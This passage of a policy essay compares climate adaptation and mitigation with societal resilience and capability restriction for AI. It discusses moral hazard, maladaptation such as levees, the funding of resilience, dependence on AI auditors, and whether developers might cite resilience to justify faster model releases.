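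Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found no sign that information about adaptation reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. In New Zealand, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found the effect named in their paper's title, *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*. One explanation is that planning for a flood in your own town makes climate change seem more real. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2021) ran tests in four countries and concluded that adaptation and mitigation do not undermine each other.

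A related experiment suggests that the worry might be justified when a measure sounds like a complete solution. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) told Americans about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. This reduced support for cutting emissions, partly because climate change then seemed less threatening. A sea wall is less likely to make people complacent, because it reminds them of the risk of flooding.

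These studies measure what people say shortly after reading a text. They can't show what voters do after living safely behind a sea wall for twenty years, or how governments divide a budget. Economic models are less reassuring about governments, since giving other countries money for adaptation lowered total mitigation in the simulations by de Bruin and colleagues. That result follows from treating adaptation and mitigation as substitutes, and mitigating less need not be a mistake if the adaptation works as well as governments expect. The evidence is good enough to reject the old taboo on discussing adaptation, but it doesn't rule out a government using adaptation as an excuse to mitigate less.

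### Where adaptation stops working

The IPCC distinguishes between soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a *soft limit*, a way to adapt exists but people can't get it, often because they lack the money. At a *hard limit*, no measure would prevent intolerable harm. A farmer who can't afford irrigation has reached a soft limit, which a grant could remove. Warm-water coral reefs face a hard limit because nobody can protect them from warmer water on a large enough scale. The IPCC expects 70% to 90% of them to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C.

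Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith argued in *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) that many limits to adaptation aren't known in advance. Climate models could not predict local changes well enough to show which adaptations would be necessary or whether they would cost more than cutting emissions. They concluded that the world needs both adaptation and emissions cuts. Their argument also applies to models such as AD-DICE, whose single cost curve assumes that people know what they are adapting to. For example, a city that builds a wall for half a metre of sea-level rise will have wasted much of its money if the sea rises by a metre and a half.

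Mitigation makes adaptation easier by narrowing the range of climates to prepare for. A draft of the failed Antalya agreement, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), notes that some projections before the Paris Agreement put warming above 4°C, and that warming would now reach about 2.6°C if countries fully carried out their plans. Adapting to 2.6°C would still be a large task, but coastal cities and farmers would no longer have to plan for the worst of the earlier projections.

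### When adaptation makes things worse

*Maladaptation* is an attempt to adapt that increases risk, either for the people it was meant to protect or for others. Levees, the banks that keep a river off its flood plain, are a common example. They stop the small, frequent floods, so the land behind them seems safe and people build on it. When a flood is too large for the levee, it destroys far more than it would have before people built there.

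Suppose a river floods a plain once every 20 years on average and does $40 million of damage each time. The average loss is $2 million a year. A levee that stops all but a once-in-a-century flood reduces this to $400,000. But if builders respond by putting six times as much property on the plain, the rare flood will cost $240 million, and the average loss will rise to $2.4 million a year. The added exposure outweighs the reduction in flood frequency. The levee may still be a good investment because the new homes and businesses have value, but only if its planners count the larger disaster among the costs.

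Something similar happened in New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government paid for stronger defences, and developers built homes on low-lying land that the new levees were supposed to protect. Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences in 2005 and flooded about 80% of the city. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that federal efforts to make dangerous places safer had encouraged people to build there. Local governments had little reason to object, because they gained from the development while the federal government paid for much of the protection and recovery.

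A rule against building behind a new levee would prevent most of this, but it has to be in place before houses are built. Once thousands of families live on the flood plain, moving them is expensive and unpopular, and the usual response is to raise the levee.

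## Which climate lessons carry over to AI?

Climate policy's lessons about money, limits and dangerous dependence carry over to AI fairly well. Its lessons about timing mostly don't, because emission cuts work slowly and last, while restrictions on AI work immediately but soon lose their effect. AI companies might also use talk of resilience to justify releasing models sooner, which is a new version of the old worry about complacency. They have a motive to do this, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

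### Who draws the comparison, and who objects

Bernardi and colleagues compare restricting AI capabilities to climate mitigation because both address a risk at its source. They compare societal adaptation to AI with climate adaptation, and use the analogy mainly to explain their terms.

Others use the climate comparison to argue for fairness. Even if powerful AI systems are safe and their developers mean well, workers in a country that built none of them could lose their livelihoods years before they see any benefit. Low-lying countries are in a similar position, since they suffer from emissions that mostly came from elsewhere.

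*Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, asks whether work on alignment and governance is overshadowing other responses to AI, as climate mitigation once overshadowed adaptation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing a practice from environmental policy called *adaptive management*, which means revising a policy as evidence about its effects comes in.

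The same history can also support restriction. According to *What AI governance can learn from climate*, AI policy is ignoring climate lessons about precaution and *lock-in*, in which early choices become very hard to reverse. A new coal plant may run for decades, and nobody can recall published model weights. Climate history therefore doesn't by itself favour adaptation. The lesson people draw from it depends on whether they think the worst failure was neglecting people already at risk or cutting emissions too late.

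Critics doubt that the comparison is close enough to teach much. *Analysis of key AI analogies* examines seven analogies, including climate change and electricity, and warns that relying on any one of them creates blind spots. Climate scientists agree that people are causing warming, while AI researchers disagree much more about the risks. Independent academics and public networks lead climate research, whereas private companies employ many of the leading AI experts. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), a Chatham House comment published on Wired-Gov, objects to putting AI on the same scale as nuclear weapons and climate change, because the parallel distorts the debate about regulation.

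*Notes from the other existential risk* adds that AI's large benefits make restraint harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels, which nobody claimed would cure cancer. This contrast seems overstated. Fossil fuels powered hospitals, farms and factories, which is a large part of why cutting emissions has been so hard.

### Where AI differs from the climate

| | Climate change | AI | What the difference favours for AI |
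|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Emissions build up over decades | Capabilities can spread within months | Restriction at first, adaptation in the long run |
| **Adversaries** | Storms don't plan | Attackers look for weak targets | Restriction, plus defences that protect everyone |
| **Measurement** | Scientists can measure warming and estimate much of the damage | AI's role in a harm is often indirect | Adaptation that works whatever the cause |
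| **Number of sources** | Billions of emitters | A few leading developers | Restriction of the newest capabilities |
| **Self-defence** | Carbon dioxide can't build a sea wall | AI can find and repair software flaws | Adaptation, if defenders get the tools early |

The difference in speed between climate change and AI matters most. If a country emits 10 million tonnes less carbon dioxide than usual this year and then returns to its old level, its cumulative emissions stay 10 million tonnes lower, so the benefit lasts. But if a developer withholds a hacking capability for six months and someone else then publishes an equally capable model, most of the protection ends.

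For AI, restriction can help on the first day, but adaptation may have to take over within months. This reverses the order that de Bruin and colleagues found for the climate, where adaptation reduces most of the damage at first and mitigation contributes more later. Bosello and colleagues advise that most spending on climate adaptation can wait until damage grows. This is a poor guide for AI, because a hospital that waits for the first attacks before buying backups may get them too late. Bernardi and colleagues give a slower example, in which AI disrupts the labour market so badly that society becomes unstable. Helping workers early would be easier than restoring stability afterwards.

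Partial adaptation is less valuable against attackers than against climate hazards, because attackers can plan around it. A sea wall doesn't make the next storm more likely to hit an unprotected town, but a well-defended hospital may lead criminals to attack a weaker one. This favours keeping the most dangerous capabilities from criminals and fixing software that every hospital uses. It isn't entirely an argument for restriction, however, because some criminals, unlike storms, can be deterred by police.

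On measurement, Bernardi and colleagues write that AI's causal roles are often "quite indirect, diffuse and unpredictable", far more so than those of climate change or smoking. A hospital may never learn whether an intruder used AI. Backups help either way, so officials can justify them without knowing, but restricting AI capabilities requires someone to identify which ones are dangerous.

The same uncertainty makes adaptation harder to fund. A resilience fund that counted only attacks proven to involve AI would undervalue backups, much as a climate fund could undervalue a sea wall by using the climate convention's narrow definition. Companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

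Restricting the newest AI models should be easier than cutting emissions, because far fewer companies can build them than can burn coal. That advantage largely disappears within a few years, as more developers gain the same capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By their latest count, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

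The strongest argument for adaptation is that AI can supply defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match. Defenders still benefited, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet was rougher in its early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

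However, a defence can also increase the hazard. *Power Couple?* (2026) models this for the climate. AI may help people adapt to warming, so worse climate damage increases demand for AI, and the extra computing raises emissions unless the added electricity is carbon-free. Defensive AI could have a similar effect. If hospitals and banks want ever better models to find flaws in their systems, developers have another reason to build them, and attackers will probably get equivalent ones later.

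### Preparing is not giving up

Climate policymakers lost years by treating adaptation as defeat. Fake political videos show why AI policymakers shouldn't repeat the mistake, because the tools for making them are already too widespread for any restriction to recall. Governments can still criminalise election interference, social media companies can check that accounts belong to real people, and cameras can record where and when a picture was taken. People can support all of these measures and still oppose the release of a more dangerous model next year.

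People also adapt without official help. *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that forecasts of disaster often assume society will not change, and that people are already learning to distrust videos from unknown sources. This distrust also makes real footage from bystanders less credible. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

Adaptation to AI is hardly taboo now, though. The OpenAI Foundation has made it a major programme, and RAND argues that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and on the society around them. People now seem at least as likely to make the opposite mistake of treating restriction as hopeless.

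### A separate budget

In 2010, governments agreed to give climate adaptation the same priority as cutting emissions, but they have never funded the two equally. Kapoor and Narayanan give a political reason to expect the same for AI resilience. A president can restrict AI companies with a single order, and they describe doing so as "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which they argue the US government is not good at providing.

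The OpenAI Foundation's pledge shows both the value of a separate budget and the difficulty of keeping one. Zaremba describes AI resilience as its own programme, apart from the foundation's work on disease and jobs, but it shares the $25 billion pledge with curing diseases. Resilience could get less of that money because a treatment for Alzheimer's disease is easier to celebrate than an epidemic that never happens. Within the resilience programme, spending on model safety could also leave less for hospitals' defences.

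A separate budget also needs a dependable income, which the Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund lacked. Because the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, an AI disaster that hurt the company would leave less money for resilience when people needed it most.

The ratio of restriction to defence should vary by risk, because cyberattacks and biological weapons call for different mixes. A guaranteed minimum would protect funding for defence and let officials move the rest of the money to wherever it helps most.

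### Where defences run out

*Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* illustrates a soft limit to adaptation with a hypothetical AI case. A group in a poor region tries to build a digital banking system, but enemies using AI break into every version until the group gives up and the region keeps using cash. Later, a foreign company sells the region a finished system with AI protection, and the region comes to depend on a supplier that could exploit it. The limit is soft because good defences existed, but the region lacked the expertise to build them.

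The essay concludes that resilience in rich countries does not give developers a "blank cheque" to release dangerous models. This conclusion is most convincing for open-weight models, which people in nearly every country can download on the day of release. But developers can't wait until every country is ready, since that would also deprive poorer countries of useful models. It is more practical for developers to help build defences where they deploy their models, as the essay suggests. The essay also acknowledges that "the developing world" is too broad a category, since India could adapt in ways that the Democratic Republic of Congo probably couldn't.

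Money doesn't remove every limit to adaptation. *Always Account for Adaptation* warns that adaptation could fail if capabilities are secret, held by only a few, and very sudden. Restricting a model can make this more likely, because keeping it private concentrates its capabilities, and keeping quiet about it leaves everyone else unprepared. Developers can avoid part of the problem by announcing what a model can do while withholding it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

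### Defences that invite dependence

AI systems that check other AI systems could encourage dependence on AI, much as levees encouraged building on flood plains. Bernardi and colleagues expect that AI decision-makers may produce work that people can't supervise alone, which would lead organisations to rely on AI auditors.

Suppose a government agency lets an AI system decide 1,000 benefit claims a day, and the system makes one serious error a day. The agency adds an AI auditor that catches 90% of the errors, so only one gets through every ten days. Reassured, the managers give the system 20,000 claims a day. It now makes 20 serious errors a day and the auditor misses two of them, twice as many as before the agency had an auditor. The agency may also have too few staff left to take the work back.

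*Always Account for Adaptation* suggests that people are unlikely to keep relying on AI agents that prove unreliable, which is a reason for optimism. That is probably right when failures are frequent and visible. But a good auditor could remove the small failures that would have kept people cautious, just as a levee stops small floods. The agency could reduce this danger by estimating, before it approves the auditor, how much its use of AI will grow, and by planting errors to see whether the auditor still finds them.

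### Could promises of resilience excuse faster release?

*Moral hazard* arises when protection against a loss leads people to take bigger risks. Experiments found little sign that learning about adaptation makes the public less willing to cut emissions, but this is weak evidence about how AI companies would behave, since they decide when to release their own models and profit from doing so.

Suppose a developer will release any model that it expects to do less than $100 million of damage. If better defences halve the damage from every model, the developer can release one that is twice as dangerous, and society ends up no safer. This happens only if concern about harm was holding the developer back. *Notes on risk compensation* guessed that the effect on AI was weak because developers weren't showing much restraint, but that it could become strong once systems offered enormous benefits along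 with large risks.

OpenAI has since shown more restraint. In August 2026, its *Pacing our model development* announced that the company was slowing the growth of some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. This is evidence against the charge that OpenAI simply leaves society to cope. But it also means that safety concerns now affect the company's pace, so it could be tempted to speed up if defences improve.

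OpenAI's statements about resilience support both readings. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls resilience an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models so that both the company and society can learn from each one. OpenAI had earlier written that this policy gives "society time to adapt" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). If releasing models is how society becomes resilient, a company can defend almost any release as a contribution to resilience. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that the principles also provide a rationale for some of OpenAI's unusual business decisions.

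Altman, however, writes that resilience is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it released a particular model sooner because society was better prepared. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a company would have little reason to say so. No government seems to have made such a statement either. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House instead asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos any further, apparently because of its hacking ability.

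Evidence from other settings is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that companies may take excessive risks if they expect a government to rescue them, but studies of this effect have had conflicting results. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and they did so more often when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, competition can make them hurry even without a promise of resilience. Such a promise might still help them justify a decision that competition had already pushed them towards.

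Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. They are right, because this gives companies less reason to oppose resilience. But for the same reason, a company's support for resilience is weak evidence that it would accept a restriction.

Clear conditions for release would make it harder to use promises of future defences as an excuse for releasing a model now. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* found that prominent governance frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information should cause it. Altman's statement that OpenAI might someday "trade off some empowerment for more resilience" also doesn't specify what would cause the change. Before training a model, a developer could publish which defences must be working before release and who will test them. A pledge to pay for hospital backups in three years would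 then not justify releasing a model today.
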